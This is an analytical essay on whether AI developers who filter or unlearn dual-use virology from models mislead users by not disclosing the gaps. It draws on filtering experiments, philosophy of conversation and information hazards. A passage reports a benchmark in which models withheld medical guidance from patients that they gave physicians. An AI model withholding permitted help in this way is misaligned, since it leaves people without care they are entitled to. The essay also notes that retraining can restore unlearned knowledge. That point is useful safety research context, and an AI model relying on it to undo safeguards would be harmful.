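# Undisclosed Knowledge Gaps in Filtered AI Models and Users' Epistemic Autonomy

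## How knowledge is removed from a model and what the user sees afterwards

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about science because developers train them on large amounts of text, including scientific papers. Some of those papers report dual-use science, which is research that can be used for both good and harm. Research on how a virus spreads helps people design vaccines, but it might also help someone start an outbreak. Some developers therefore delete documents on such subjects before training, or alter the finished model so that it can no longer produce what it learned about them. The model still answers questions on related subjects. If neither its answers nor its documentation mentions the removed subject, the user faces an undisclosed gap.

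Such gaps raise a concern about epistemic autonomy, a person's ability to decide for themselves what to believe, whom to trust and where to look next. Someone who doesn't know what a source leaves out will find it difficult to choose where to look next. Relying on an incomplete source does not by itself take away a person's autonomy, since every library is incomplete.

### How a model acquires a fact

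A language model begins with no knowledge. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, it receives text in small pieces called tokens and predicts each next token. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. If many documents mention Paris as the capital of France, these adjustments make the model more likely to answer "Paris" when asked for the French capital. The fact is not stored as a separate entry, so neither a developer nor the model can consult an index to see what is missing.

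Models tend to recall a fact more reliably when it appears in more of their training documents. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an open model whose training text is public on 1,197 simple facts in twelve languages. For each fact, they counted the training documents that mention both of its halves, such as "France" and "Paris". Late in training, the probability of correct recall rose almost linearly with the logarithm of that count (a correlation of 0.93). In English, a crude rule that predicted recall whenever at least 108 documents contained the pair was right 82% of the time.

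That is a correlation, but a controlled test points the same way. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), researchers planted invented facts in the training text of small models. Accuracy climbed quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. A developer who wants to keep a model from learning about something therefore probably doesn't need to find every mention of it, since deleting most of the documents should prevent most of the learning. Every model also lacks a lot of knowledge that nobody removed, simply because few people wrote about it.

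### Three places to intervene

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, divide a developer's control over a model into three stages. They rate changes made through the training data as fundamental, changes made by tuning after pretraining as persistent, and changes made at the moment of use as superficial. The three usual ways of keeping a subject from users fit this scheme.

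In data filtering, the developer removes documents on a chosen subject before training, so the model never learns from them. Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose, have favoured this method. For example, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data of one such model, Evo 2, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants.

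Unlearning starts from a model that already has the knowledge. The developer assembles a forget set, the material the model should lose, and a retain set, the material it should keep, and then trains the model further. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, write the usual objective as a sum of two parts:

total loss = average loss on the forget set + λ × average loss on the retain set

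The loss is a score that training lowers. On the retain set, it is usually the ordinary penalty for bad predictions. On the forget set, the developer chooses a different penalty that falls as the model stops giving the unwanted answers. The number λ sets how much weight training gives to preserving the rest of the model's knowledge. Gu and colleagues sort the methods into three families. The first trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions from the forget set, the second scrambles the model's internal representation of the material, and the third lowers the probability the model assigns to the correct answers.

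These methods may hide knowledge rather than delete it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal, which eliminates the influence of particular training data on the parameters, from suppression of outputs, and attributes much confusion to treating the two as interchangeable. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, note that further training can rapidly undo unlearning, while filtering holds up better. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured the difference, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In their largest models, restoring the lost medical knowledge took about 13 times as much text after their strictest form of filtering as after a leading unlearning method. A user who only types questions may get no more knowledge from an unlearned model than from a filtered one, but someone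 who can retrain the model often can.

Blocking restricts the model's answers but leaves the knowledge in the model. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, or runs separate classifiers that check the question before the model answers and the answer before it reaches the user. Because the model still has the knowledge, the developer can lift the block for a biologist with a good reason to ask. Only filtering and unlearning aim to leave the model without the knowledge, and if they succeed, the model has nothing to withhold when the user asks.

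### What one filter removed

Developers publish little about their own filters, so the best account of the process comes from a research project. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch that differed only in how their training data was filtered. They aimed to remove the kind of knowledge measured by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice biology test that serves as a proxy for weapons-relevant knowledge but is not especially dangerous itself.

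The filter has two steps, the first of which uses a keyword blocklist. To build the list, the team had another language model go through 15,231 papers on the target subjects and pick out scientific terms unlikely to occur in general text. A second pass checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. The team then kept only terms for which at least 40% of occurrences came from papers on the target subjects rather than from general biology papers. The final list had 6,178 entries. A sample of it contains names of obscure viruses and laboratory products, but also "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics". A simple text search then went through the training documents, more than 400 million in pretraining alone, and flagged every one that contained two or more of the terms.

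The second step is a classifier, a small language model that the team trained on 198,184 labelled documents to recognise the target material. It gives each flagged document a score between 0 and 1, and those below 0.0105 return to the training set. With a cutoff this low, a document returns only if it looks almost certain not to contain the target material.

O'Brien and colleagues focused on two filters. The strong filter uses only the blocklist and discards everything it flags. The weak filter does the same throughout pretraining and uses the classifier only in the final training stage, which is shorter and uses text with a larger share of scientific papers and worked instructions. Random guessing scores 25% on WMDP-Bio.

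| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining documents removed | 0 | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Final-stage documents removed | 0 | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| WMDP-Bio, answer options shown | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| WMDP-Bio, answer options not shown | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| MMLU, a broad exam-style test | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

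The two WMDP-Bio rows differ because the options in a multiple-choice test can give away the answer. Three other language models, given only the options, all picked the right one on 405 questions, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped those questions from the version that shows the options. In the harder version, the model never sees the options together, and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to each answer separately. The filtered models score at about chance on this version. They still do somewhat better than chance when the options are shown, perhaps because some shortcuts or knowledge remain. Filtering barely changes the general scores. The weak filter's apparent gain comes almost entirely from one reading test and is weak evidence of a real improvement.

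The filter roughly works and, by these measures, does little harm, but it also removes far more than its target. O'Brien and colleagues write that they "erred on the side of over-filtering" to let as little as possible slip through. On labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the target material, but between 42% and 56% of what it flagged was something else. For another of their models, the team ran the classifier over the flagged pretraining documents with a cutoff of 0.5. This filter discarded only 0.94% of pretraining documents, against 8.42% for the blocklist alone. If the classifier is roughly accurate, around nine in ten of the documents the blocklist removed were probably harmless.

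The weak filter removed some harmless documents even after the classifier had reviewed them, including an encyclopedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, a news item on oil prices, and a programmer's question about disguising source code. Losing one article is unlikely to affect what a model knows about basketball, but if the literature on a harmless subject is full of blocked terms, the filter may remove most of what the model would have learned from. Public health writing about viruses is probably one example. The tests might not reveal this damage, because O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of both MMLU subsets they used to check harmless knowledge, since it overlapped too much with WMDP-Bio. They concede that removing so much data may change a model's behaviour in ways that standard benchmarks miss. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post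 on the same work by the research group behind it, takes a more relaxed view of the scores and concludes that removing too little is the more common problem. That is a reasonable reading for someone concerned mainly with misuse, but it is less helpful to a user whose question is on the border of the removed subject.

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the relevant abstract, the models answered questions about it nearly as well as the unfiltered one. A chatbot that can search the web may therefore make up for its missing knowledge if it finds the right page, but the same model without search will not.

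Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran a comparable experiment on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). The team scored each pretraining document with a classifier, deleted those above a threshold and trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing yields 25%, so the margin over chance shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, which the company describes as a 33% reduction. Tests of harmless abilities showed no significant drop at that threshold, though in the team's trials an overly aggressive filter mostly harmed knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. Two thirds of the margin remained, so a filtered model may still have patchy knowledge of a subject.

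### Four replies to one question

Suppose a student asks a filtered model what scientists know about how avian influenza might become transmissible between mammals. The subject has a published literature and has caused public controversy. It is also the kind of topic a filter would catch, since WMDP-Bio includes a question about it. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to hold conversations, so their results do not show how such a model would reply to the student. The four replies below are invented.

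The model might refuse: "I can't help with questions about how this virus could come to spread between mammals." The student then knows she has run into a limit, and she can go to a library. A developer can train a filtered model to refuse like this, within limits. Rathi and Radford taught models without medical knowledge to decline medical questions. Models learned to do this well when individual medical words and phrases had been removed from their training text, but when whole documents had been removed, which is the usual method, they refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

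The model might say "I don't know," which is honest and better than an invented answer. *BLADE* (2026), a paper on an unlearning method, points out that a plausible wrong answer may mislead people, whereas an evidently empty one signals that the knowledge is absent. But the student cannot tell whether science has no answer, whether the answer is too obscure or too recent for the model to have learned, or whether the developer removed it. More elaborate wording need not help. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists stock replies for use in unlearning, including "I haven't learned about that topic" and "That hasn't been included in my training data." The second would be literally true of a filtered model, but it would still give the student no reason to suspect that the developer had chosen to leave the material out.

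Or she gets a fluent answer that leaves out the research she asked about: "Avian influenza circulates mainly among wild birds and poultry. Mammals can catch it, often through contact with infected birds, and health agencies watch for new cases." Every sentence is true, the answer reads like a complete, short encyclopedia entry, and nothing in it would prompt her to look for the missing research.

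Finally, the model might fabricate an answer, such as "Researchers have studied this question and concluded that the virus cannot pass from one mammal to another." This is false but sounds as confident as the true answer above. Rathi and Radford saw similar failures in their filtered models. When asked about everyday medical complaints, some models produced irrelevant or endlessly repeating text, which no one would mistake for an answer, while others gave replies that were mostly coherent and entirely wrong. These models were small, and larger ones might behave differently. Researchers would need to measure how often models with removed knowledge admit their ignorance.

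The student may not know that the developer removed anything, which subjects it removed, or that the answer on her screen is affected. She may know some of these without knowing the rest. The developer might state in the model card, the document that describes a model and its limits, that it filtered hazardous material out of the training data. She would then know that something was removed, but not what. If the card also named dual-use virology, she would know the subject, but she might think of her question as ordinary epidemiology and not connect the two. A refusal would show her that this answer is limited, but not whether anything was removed, because a model that has all its knowledge but is blocked from sharing it could produce the same sentence.

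The developer knows more than the student does, because it knows that it filtered and has the list of terms or the classifier. It is much harder for the developer to tell which answers changed, because a filter deletes documents and a document rarely belongs to one subject. O'Brien and colleagues never measured how accurate their filters were on the real training text, because labelling enough of it by hand would have been too much work. A developer in that position could truthfully tell the student that it had cut back the training text on virology, but not whether this had changed the answer about poultry and wild birds.

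## The case that silence about removed knowledge misleads users

Nobody seems to have published a full argument that a filtered model misleads its users if they don't hear about the filter. The parts exist in work on conversation, news and chatbots, whose authors mostly had other cases in mind. Assembled in its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. When a general-purpose model gives a fluent answer to a factual question, a user can reasonably take it to cover the main things people know about the question.
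2. A model with a removed subject will sometimes answer fluently while leaving out well-known research, and nothing in the answer will show this.
3. The developer knows that it removed the subject and can foresee such answers. The user doesn't know, and can't tell from the answer.
4. A user who knew about the gap could look elsewhere or trust the answer less.
5. Someone who knowingly lets others rely on a false impression, and could easily correct it, misleads them.

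Therefore, a developer that removes a subject without telling users misleads those who ask about that subject or one close to it.

Experiments are needed to establish how often models leave research out in this way, and the argument would lose most of its force if models reliably disclosed these gaps. The other premises depend more on what users can reasonably expect from an answer and what developers owe them.

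### What a fluent answer implies

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher H. P. Grice (1975) explains how speakers convey more than they literally state. He observes that people in conversation usually cooperate towards some shared purpose, so hearers expect a contribution to be true, relevant, clear and as informative as the purpose requires. In one of his examples, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The driver can conclude that the garage is probably open, because otherwise the reply would be irrelevant. Grice calls this kind of unstated message an implicature.

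A speaker can give too little information in several ways. He can openly decline to say more, so the hearer knows there is more. He may also be unable to say more without guessing. Grice imagines someone planning a holiday in France who asks where a friend lives and is told, "Somewhere in the South of France." The traveler obviously needs the name of the town, so he infers that the speaker doesn't know it. But Grice warns that a speaker who quietly says less than he should may mislead the hearer.

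The holidaymaker notices that something is missing because he knows his friend must live in a particular place. The student who asked about avian influenza is worse off because she has never heard of the research on transmission between mammals, so a short and accurate answer about wild birds and poultry looks complete to her. A virologist reading the same answer would notice the omission and might guess that the model had never learned about the research, but a beginner, who probably depends on the model more, can miss it.

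Researchers now use Grice's categories to grade language models. In *Not What, But How* (2026), a judge decides whether each response gives adequate information without omissions, separately from any check on factual accuracy, so a true answer can still fail. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) defines the requirement by the information the speaker has to communicate, and describes an omission as leaving the listener in need of more. In most conversations, a speaker who gives the information they have also gives the listener what they need, but a filtered model can give all it has and still leave the user needing more.

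The obvious objection to using Grice here is that misleading by omission normally means holding something back, and a successfully filtered model has nothing to hold back. *Language Models in Dialogue* (Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes truthfulness, which is agreement with the facts, from honesty, which is agreement with what the speaker believes. The answer about wild birds and poultry seems to be both truthful and honest. An unlearned model is a harder case, since it may still contain the knowledge in a suppressed form.

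However, an honest speaker can leave someone with a false belief. Suppose a museum's director locked the east wing before the guide was hired, and the guide has never heard of it. When visitors ask what there is to see, he lists the rooms in the west wing, and they go home thinking they have seen the whole museum. The guide didn't lie or withhold anything, but his answer misled them.

Grice's definition also refers to the speaker's thoughts, which a language model may not have. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, avoid this problem by evaluating a model's outputs by how they function for the user, without assuming that the model believes anything. That seems enough to support the claim that an answer can mislead, but the claim that someone misled the user also requires a person or an organisation who did so.

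### The developer as the speaker

Miehling and colleagues add a rule of transparency to Grice's maxims of conversation. Speakers should make clear the limits of their expertise and evidence, and be open about which subjects they are willing to discuss. They have in mind problems such as a model's reluctance to reply "I don't know" and its lack of information about recent events. A removed subject is also a limit on expertise, so the rule appears to cover it. A model with no record of what it never learned can't easily follow the rule, but the developer has a record of what it removed.

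In the museum example, the director is more to blame than the guide. In one step of Grice's procedure for working out an implicature, the hearer reasons that the speaker "intends me to think, or is at least willing to allow me to think" the unstated message. That description fits the director well. Likewise, a developer that filters out virology presumably wants to prevent an attack, not to persuade students that the research doesn't exist. But if it foresees that some students will conclude this and does nothing, it is willing to allow them to think so.

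The comparison is imperfect because the director knows which rooms he locked, while a developer that deletes documents by keyword may not know which answers got worse. The developer also takes no part in the student's conversation, so it would be unfair to accuse it of misleading her with that particular answer. The accusation is more convincing when applied to what the developer tells the public. If it advertises a model for scientific questions and publishes a description of the training data that omits the filter, it has told readers less than they need to know. Grice notes that a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a clause that makes clear he is not being fully cooperative. A developer could do the same for a model with one sentence about the removed subject, provided that users see it.

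### Reasoning from a source's silence

A second argument does not require a speaker. People often infer that something hasn't happened because their usual sources haven't mentioned it. In *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011), Sanford Goldberg, a philosopher at Northwestern University, argues that this can be a perfectly good inference under certain conditions.

*How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* illustrates Goldberg's account with the example of Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States. She dismisses the rumour because the newspapers would have reported it. Goldberg lists five conditions that together make a belief formed this way reliable enough to count as knowledge, except in certain cases where it is true by luck. The table applies these conditions to Victoria and to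 the student, who might infer that nobody has studied how the virus could spread between mammals.

| Condition | Victoria and the newspapers | The student and a filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| A source exists that tends to report such matters | Newspapers report wars | The model answers questions about viruses |
| The source reliably finds and reports them | A newspaper would learn of a war and publish the news | Fails, because the filter removed most of the research |
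| The source has had enough time | An hour or so is enough | Met for research published well before training |
| The person has come across no report | She has seen no news of a war | The answer doesn't mention the research |
| The person would have come across any report | Her internet connection works | She asked directly and read the answer |

The filter breaks only one condition, that the model had a fair chance to learn about the research. The student can verify that she asked the question and that the answer mentioned no such research, and she may be able to look up when the model's training ended, but she has no way to check the condition that the filter breaks.

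Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, restate Goldberg's conditions so that they also apply to sources that aren't people, such as eyesight. The source needs to track whether something is true and make the evidence available, but it doesn't need to investigate or report anything. This answers the objection that a filtered model has nothing to hold back. A smoke alarm with a flat battery has nothing to hold back either, but someone who relies on its silence may not learn of a fire in time to escape.

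They express good coverage as a principle: for a high proportion of claims *p*, a person who relies on the source has evidence for *p* if and only if *p* is true. Where the principle holds, a person who lacks enough evidence to justify believing *p* is thereby justified in believing that *p* is false. But because the principle requires only a high proportion of claims, a model could satisfy it for science as a whole and still fail badly for dual-use virology, which is a tiny part of science. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored almost as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, so a user who judged them by their overall record would have had little warning of the gap.

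The objection that sensible users already know models are incomplete, and so should read nothing into a model's silence, is right for obscure facts and for weak models. Even O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model did only modestly better than guessing on the harder version of WMDP-Bio, so its silence on a point of virology would have meant little. The coverage argument therefore applies only if the model could have answered questions about the missing research had the developer not removed it.

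The reply is less persuasive for more capable models. As a rough rule, a user can assume that such a model probably knows about subjects people have written about a lot. The rule isn't foolproof, but it gives her some idea of when silence matters. It fails for filtered models, because a filter removes a subject however much people have written about it. The avian influenza research caused a public controversy, so the student would have good reason to expect a capable model to mention it.

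Misplaced trust in a source's silence can also lead someone to reject the truth when they hear it elsewhere. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* describes Jim, a white factory worker in 1980s Detroit who hears a co-worker say that the police keep stopping Black drivers for no good reason. Jim doesn't believe it, because he thinks his newspaper would have reported it. The claim is true, and Jim hasn't read about it because of racial injustice. A biosecurity filter omits information for a very different reason, but it could put a user in a similar position. If the student heard about the influenza research from a lecturer and then checked with a filtered model, she might start to doubt the lecturer.

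In a column for the Illinois Times, Goldberg describes a friend who denied that extreme poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, on the grounds that he would have heard about it. Goldberg also points out that many people still expect a level of local news coverage that disappeared when local outlets closed. Users could make the same mistake with a model if a new version had a filter that the old one lacked.

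A user misled by the model's silence was not necessarily careless. Goldberg holds that a person can be justified in reasoning from silence, even when her conclusion is wrong, as long as she is sensitive to the conditions that normally make her sources reliable. A student who has never heard of data filtering may well meet this condition. But one who knows that developers filter hazardous biology, and not which parts, has reason to distrust the model's silence on every question about viruses, including those the filtering did not affect. If the developer named the removed subject, she could keep relying on the model for the rest.

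### Deciding where to look next

The third argument concerns epistemic autonomy. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes inquiry as a self-directed process and borrows a list of its tasks from the philosopher de Ridder. An inquirer has to ask good questions, choose a strategy, recognise when she has an answer, assess the evidence, and judge whether she has considered most of the relevant lines of investigation. People who do these tasks badly can have an illusion of understanding, in which they mistake a shallow search for a thorough one.

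An undisclosed gap interferes most with the last of these tasks. The student stops because she thinks she has finished, so she never considers a different strategy. A refusal would give her less information about influenza but leave her better able to decide what to do next. On this view, a person needs some knowledge of a source's limits to direct her own inquiry.

The fact that libraries don't put up signs for books they never bought is a poor excuse for a developer's silence about the subjects removed from a language model. A reader can search a library's catalogue to find out that a book isn't there, but a language model has nothing comparable. Readers also expect a library to select its books, while users may not know that the developer selected subjects. These differences don't prove that the developer has a duty to give notice.

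Clark and colleagues also discuss a trade-off between error and ignorance. Some people want a source with few errors, even if it leaves a lot out, while others accept more errors in exchange for broad coverage. Clark and colleagues represent this preference as a number between 0 and 1 that varies from user to user. A filter increases ignorance about one subject for all users, whatever their preference. That may be justified, but a user who wants broad coverage can't compensate by consulting a second source if she doesn't know she needs one. Clark and colleagues suggest that developers could direct users to better sources with little loss of autonomy. Their examples, such as software documentation, are harmless, and directing users to research that the developer considers dangerous is more delicate.

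The most direct support for a duty of notice comes from Karnatak and colleagues, who ask what makes it reasonable to rely on a particular answer. One of their conditions is epistemic humility, which requires a system to communicate the limits of its competence when the user is deciding whether to rely on it. Another is epistemic access, the user's practical ability to inspect and challenge an answer, which includes being able to work out what omissions shaped it. Doing well on one condition can't make up for failing another. An answer affected by an undisclosed gap fails on access, and usually on humility too, even if every sentence in it is true.

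This framework applies only when a model's answers shape what people believe about things that matter, especially in professional work. It therefore gives a public health officer a stronger claim to be told about removed knowledge than someone settling a bet. Its principles don't specify how much disclosure is enough.

Karnatak and colleagues come closest to the case of removed knowledge when they discuss refusals. Their example is IatroBench, a 2026 test of whether safety measures lead models to withhold medical help. Gringras gave six models 60 clinical scenarios and collected 3,600 responses. In a separate comparison using 22 of the scenarios, five models gave more complete guidance when the question appeared to come from a physician rather than a patient. For example, a psychiatrist got detailed instructions for safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem got a generic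 referral. Karnatak and colleagues point out that such a reply could mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that its training makes it withhold the knowledge, or that a separate filter removed the information from its answer. The user can't tell which explanation is correct, so she doesn't know how much to infer from the reply.

IatroBench also suggests that omissions are hard to notice. An automated grader found no omission harm in 73% of the responses that a physician rated as harmful because of what they left out. The models tested were mostly able to give the missing advice, so the result doesn't show how filtered models behave. But if a grader that checks for harmful omissions misses most of them, an ordinary user is unlikely to do much better.

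### The cost of the gap and the cost of silence

Filtering does some harm that a notice can't prevent. If a model can't explain how a virus spreads, a student won't get that explanation from it, even if the developer tells her why. Silence is responsible only for the harm that a notice would have prevented. If she has a good library nearby, a notice might lead her to the research, and silence harms her a lot. If she has nowhere else to look, a notice can only make her less confident in the answer she has. If she was going to check a textbook anyway, silence does her almost no harm. Disclosure therefore wouldn't resolve a complaint that filtered models contain too little information about vaccines, because that complaint is about the filter.

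An early objection to keeping hacking material out of training data is that a model that has learned nothing about security may write insecure code. If nobody with security expertise reviews that code before it goes online, attackers might take over the computers that run it and use them against other people. Ideally, the model would recognise its limits and tell the programmer to use another tool for anything sensitive. But the model may not recognise them, and a programmer in a hurry may ignore the warning.

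Supporters of filtering can reply that defence and attack require different knowledge. A programmer needs to know about common mistakes and how to avoid them, but rarely needs to know how attackers get around an operating system's protections. A developer could remove the attack techniques and keep the rest. That would help if the filter were precise, but the biology filter that O'Brien and colleagues built also removed a lot of harmless text. The claim that such a filter makes code less secure is still a prediction, and confirming it would take an experiment. But the example does show that an undisclosed gap may harm people who never used the model.

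A notice is useful only if the user acts on it. Karnatak and colleagues report on AVA-AI, an assistant that answers questions from a fixed collection of reports. When the collection held about 50 reports, the assistant declined to answer between 40% and 70% of the time, and users concluded that it wasn't very capable. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 reports, it declined less than 10% of the time, and users could more easily see a refusal as a judgement about the available evidence. Warnings on every biology answer might likewise teach users little except to ignore them. A developer would have to show notices mainly where the filter affected the answer, which is hard to determine.

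How easily the developer could correct the false impression depends on the kind of notice. Naming the removed subject in the model's documentation takes a sentence or two, but marking the affected answers is much harder, so the argument supports notice in the documentation more strongly. Even that notice might do harm if it helped someone with bad intentions, and defenders of epistemic paternalism would question whether users are always entitled to it.

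## The case that developers may leave removed knowledge unannounced

Few writers defend complete silence. Most of the opposition is to detailed notices, which would list exactly what a developer removed or mark each affected answer. Still, a case for silence can draw on ideas that many people already accept. Every source leaves things out, and a developer that never promised complete coverage has broken no promise. A notice about dangerous knowledge might point the wrong people towards it. Courts, schools and doctors also sometimes withhold information for good reasons, without first asking the people affected. A student might conclude from a model's silence that nobody has studied how avian influenza might spread between mammals. On this view, the student has made an ordinary mistake about an incomplete source, and the developer is no more to blame than the publisher of a short encyclopedia.

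### Gaps that nobody chose

All language models have gaps that nobody planned. A model's training text stops at a cutoff date, so the model has no information about later events unless it can search the web. It does worse in languages that few people write in online, and its developer may have had no access to paywalled journals. Nobody accuses the developer of deceiving someone who asks about a rare language and gets an answer with little detail. If filtering produces the same kind of answer, the argument goes, the developer shouldn't have to announce it.

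One reply is that a developer often doesn't know about its accidental gaps, whereas it chose the deliberate ones and knows which subject they concern. But suppose two students ask about avian influenza and get the same short answer, one from a model whose developer couldn't get the relevant journals and the other from a model whose developer filtered them out. Both students conclude that no one has done the research, and a warning would help both equally. As far as this one answer goes, the cause of the gap makes no difference to the students and affects only how much we can blame each developer.

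Over many questions, though, the cause of a gap also matters to users, because it affects how easily they can check an answer. Suppose each student tries a second model. That model has a fair chance of filling an accidental gap, because its developer may have obtained the journals that the first developer couldn't. But developers who worry about biological weapons are likely to filter similar material, so a second filtered model's answer would seem to confirm the first.

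The comparison with ordinary gaps also creates a problem for defenders of silence, because developers often announce the ordinary gaps they know about. Many publish a cutoff date, which takes one line and gives people a reason not to rely on the model for recent news. A line naming a removed subject would be about as short and would give people a similar reason not to rely on the model for that subject.

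The comparison with accidental gaps is a stronger argument against requiring more ambitious notices. A developer that uses a filter as broad as O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist doesn't know everything the model failed to learn beyond the targeted material. These side effects resemble accidental gaps. It would be unreasonable to expect the developer to announce gaps it can't locate, though the developer could admit that they probably exist.

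### What readers expect from textbooks and libraries

A school chemistry book doesn't explain how to make nerve gas, and it has no note pointing out the omission. Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, lists restricted school curricula among the familiar ways of withholding information. Schools restrict them partly because false or confusing material might leave pupils worse informed. Teachers sometimes go further and teach falsehoods. In one of Bullock's examples, teachers tell students that Newtonian mechanics is a complete account of motion, because this will make quantum mechanics easier to learn later. If that is acceptable, a developer that makes no claim about its model's coverage seems to do little wrong.

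But readers know what kind of book a textbook is, because its level is on the cover and its topics are listed at the front. Someone who can't find a subject in the index will assume that the book doesn't cover it. The physics student will also learn that Newton's laws aren't the whole story if she continues to university, while the user of a filtered model has no later course to fill the gaps. And because the model responds to the user's exact question, its reply looks more like a complete answer than a textbook page does.

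Textbooks also tend to mention that a dangerous subject exists but omit the details. A history of the Second World War will report that American scientists built an atomic bomb and leave out the design. The reader knows there is more to learn and can guess why it was left out. A filter that deletes whole documents can remove both the laboratory methods and the fact that the research took place, so the user has no reason to look for either.

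A chatbot is more like the librarian at a library's enquiry desk than the shelves, because it has no catalogue for users to search. Suppose a reader asks the librarian what people have written about a virus and gets two books on poultry, because the library has a policy against stocking the rest. The reader could reasonably complain that the librarian should have mentioned the policy.

The textbook analogy works well for some models. People have no reason to expect a coding assistant to know virology, and biologists who use a specialised model of protein sequences probably read its documentation and expect its training data to be selective. If people knew that general chatbots leave out hazardous science, as they know school textbooks do, an omission in a particular answer would mislead fewer of them. But they would have to learn this from somewhere, and the developers are the ones who know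 what they removed, so this defence still depends on somebody having made a more general announcement.

### Notices that point to the hazard

The argument that notices are themselves dangerous is harder to answer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, distinguishes six forms that such information can take, and half of them matter here:

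- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. A skilled engineer may need only the idea of using fission to make a bomb, and the news that someone has succeeded can encourage others to try.
- An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to particularly potent ideas or data, even if they are already public.

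Drawing attention to a threat can be dangerous. There are countless ways to do harm, and experts who publicly concentrate on one of them shorten an adversary's search for the most effective. In Bostrom's example, an adversary who sees public discussion focus on defending against viral attacks may conclude that viral weapons are more promising than explosives or chemicals. He therefore thinks it a mistake to assume that discussing an idea can do no further harm once it is in the public domain.

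Any danger from announcing a removal would come from drawing attention to particular knowledge, and it would depend on how specific the notice was. A notice that the developer removed "dual-use virology" contains no dangerous data. The idea that a virus could be a weapon is already well known, and an attacker could probably have guessed that developers worry about virology. If the notice named a single laboratory technique, the attacker would learn which of many techniques the developer's experts feared most. A list of the removed documents would tell the attacker what to read. Notices on individual answers might also be risky, since someone could ask hundreds of questions and record which ones triggered a notice.

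Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who discovers a secret may infer that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. This warning supports leaving a filter unannounced, since a notice reveals that somebody thought the subject worth removing. But it also supports disclosure, because people may discover a secret filter by asking the model questions it should be able to answer, and the discovery would probably attract more attention than a routine line in a model card.

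Bostrom catalogues possible harms from information without claiming that they justify secrecy, and he leaves open how common they are and how they compare with the benefits. He does list cases where people generally accept ignorance, including national security, anonymous voting, research on placebos, suspense in films and impartial juries. In most of these, the people without the information know they lack it. Volunteers in a drug trial usually know that some of them will get a placebo, and a cinema audience knows that the director is holding back the ending.

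O'Brien and colleagues took a middle position. They named the subject they had removed, listed the topics that WMDP-Bio covers, reported the share of documents their filters discarded, and released their models and code. They did not release the removed documents, "in an abundance of caution". They don't explain further, but another passage in their paper suggests why releasing the documents would be riskier than naming the subject. Someone who wants to retrain a filtered model needs suitable text, and O'Brien and colleagues think that good text may be the main bottleneck. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. An already sorted collection of removed documents might save an attacker some of that expense. Withholding it provides only limited protection, since the researchers took most of their training text from a public collection of web pages that others could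 search again.

Their release shows that a developer can name a removed subject without revealing its contents. It is a weaker precedent for a popular chatbot, because a technical paper's readers are mostly specialists who already know which parts of biology cause concern. A notice in a chatbot could reach millions of people who had never thought about the subject. Very few of them would be dangerous, and many more might be students with a legitimate question.

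### Keeping evidence from juries

Another defence of silence relies on epistemic paternalism, which means controlling what people can learn, without consulting them, for their own epistemic good. The philosopher Alvin Goldman coined the term in a 1991 paper. *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* explains that he applied it to cases in which someone who controls communication tries to improve an audience's beliefs by substituting their own judgement for the audience's.

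Goldman considers the seemingly common-sense principle that whoever controls the evidence on a question should give the person deciding it all the relevant evidence that is easy to provide. American courts routinely break this principle by keeping hearsay and a defendant's past crimes from jurors, partly because jurors might give them too much weight. In a passage that Pritchard (2013) quotes in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, Goldman compares the people who wrote these rules of evidence to parents who keep dangerous toys away from children. He judges such practices by whether they lead people to the truth, and he thinks that they sometimes do.

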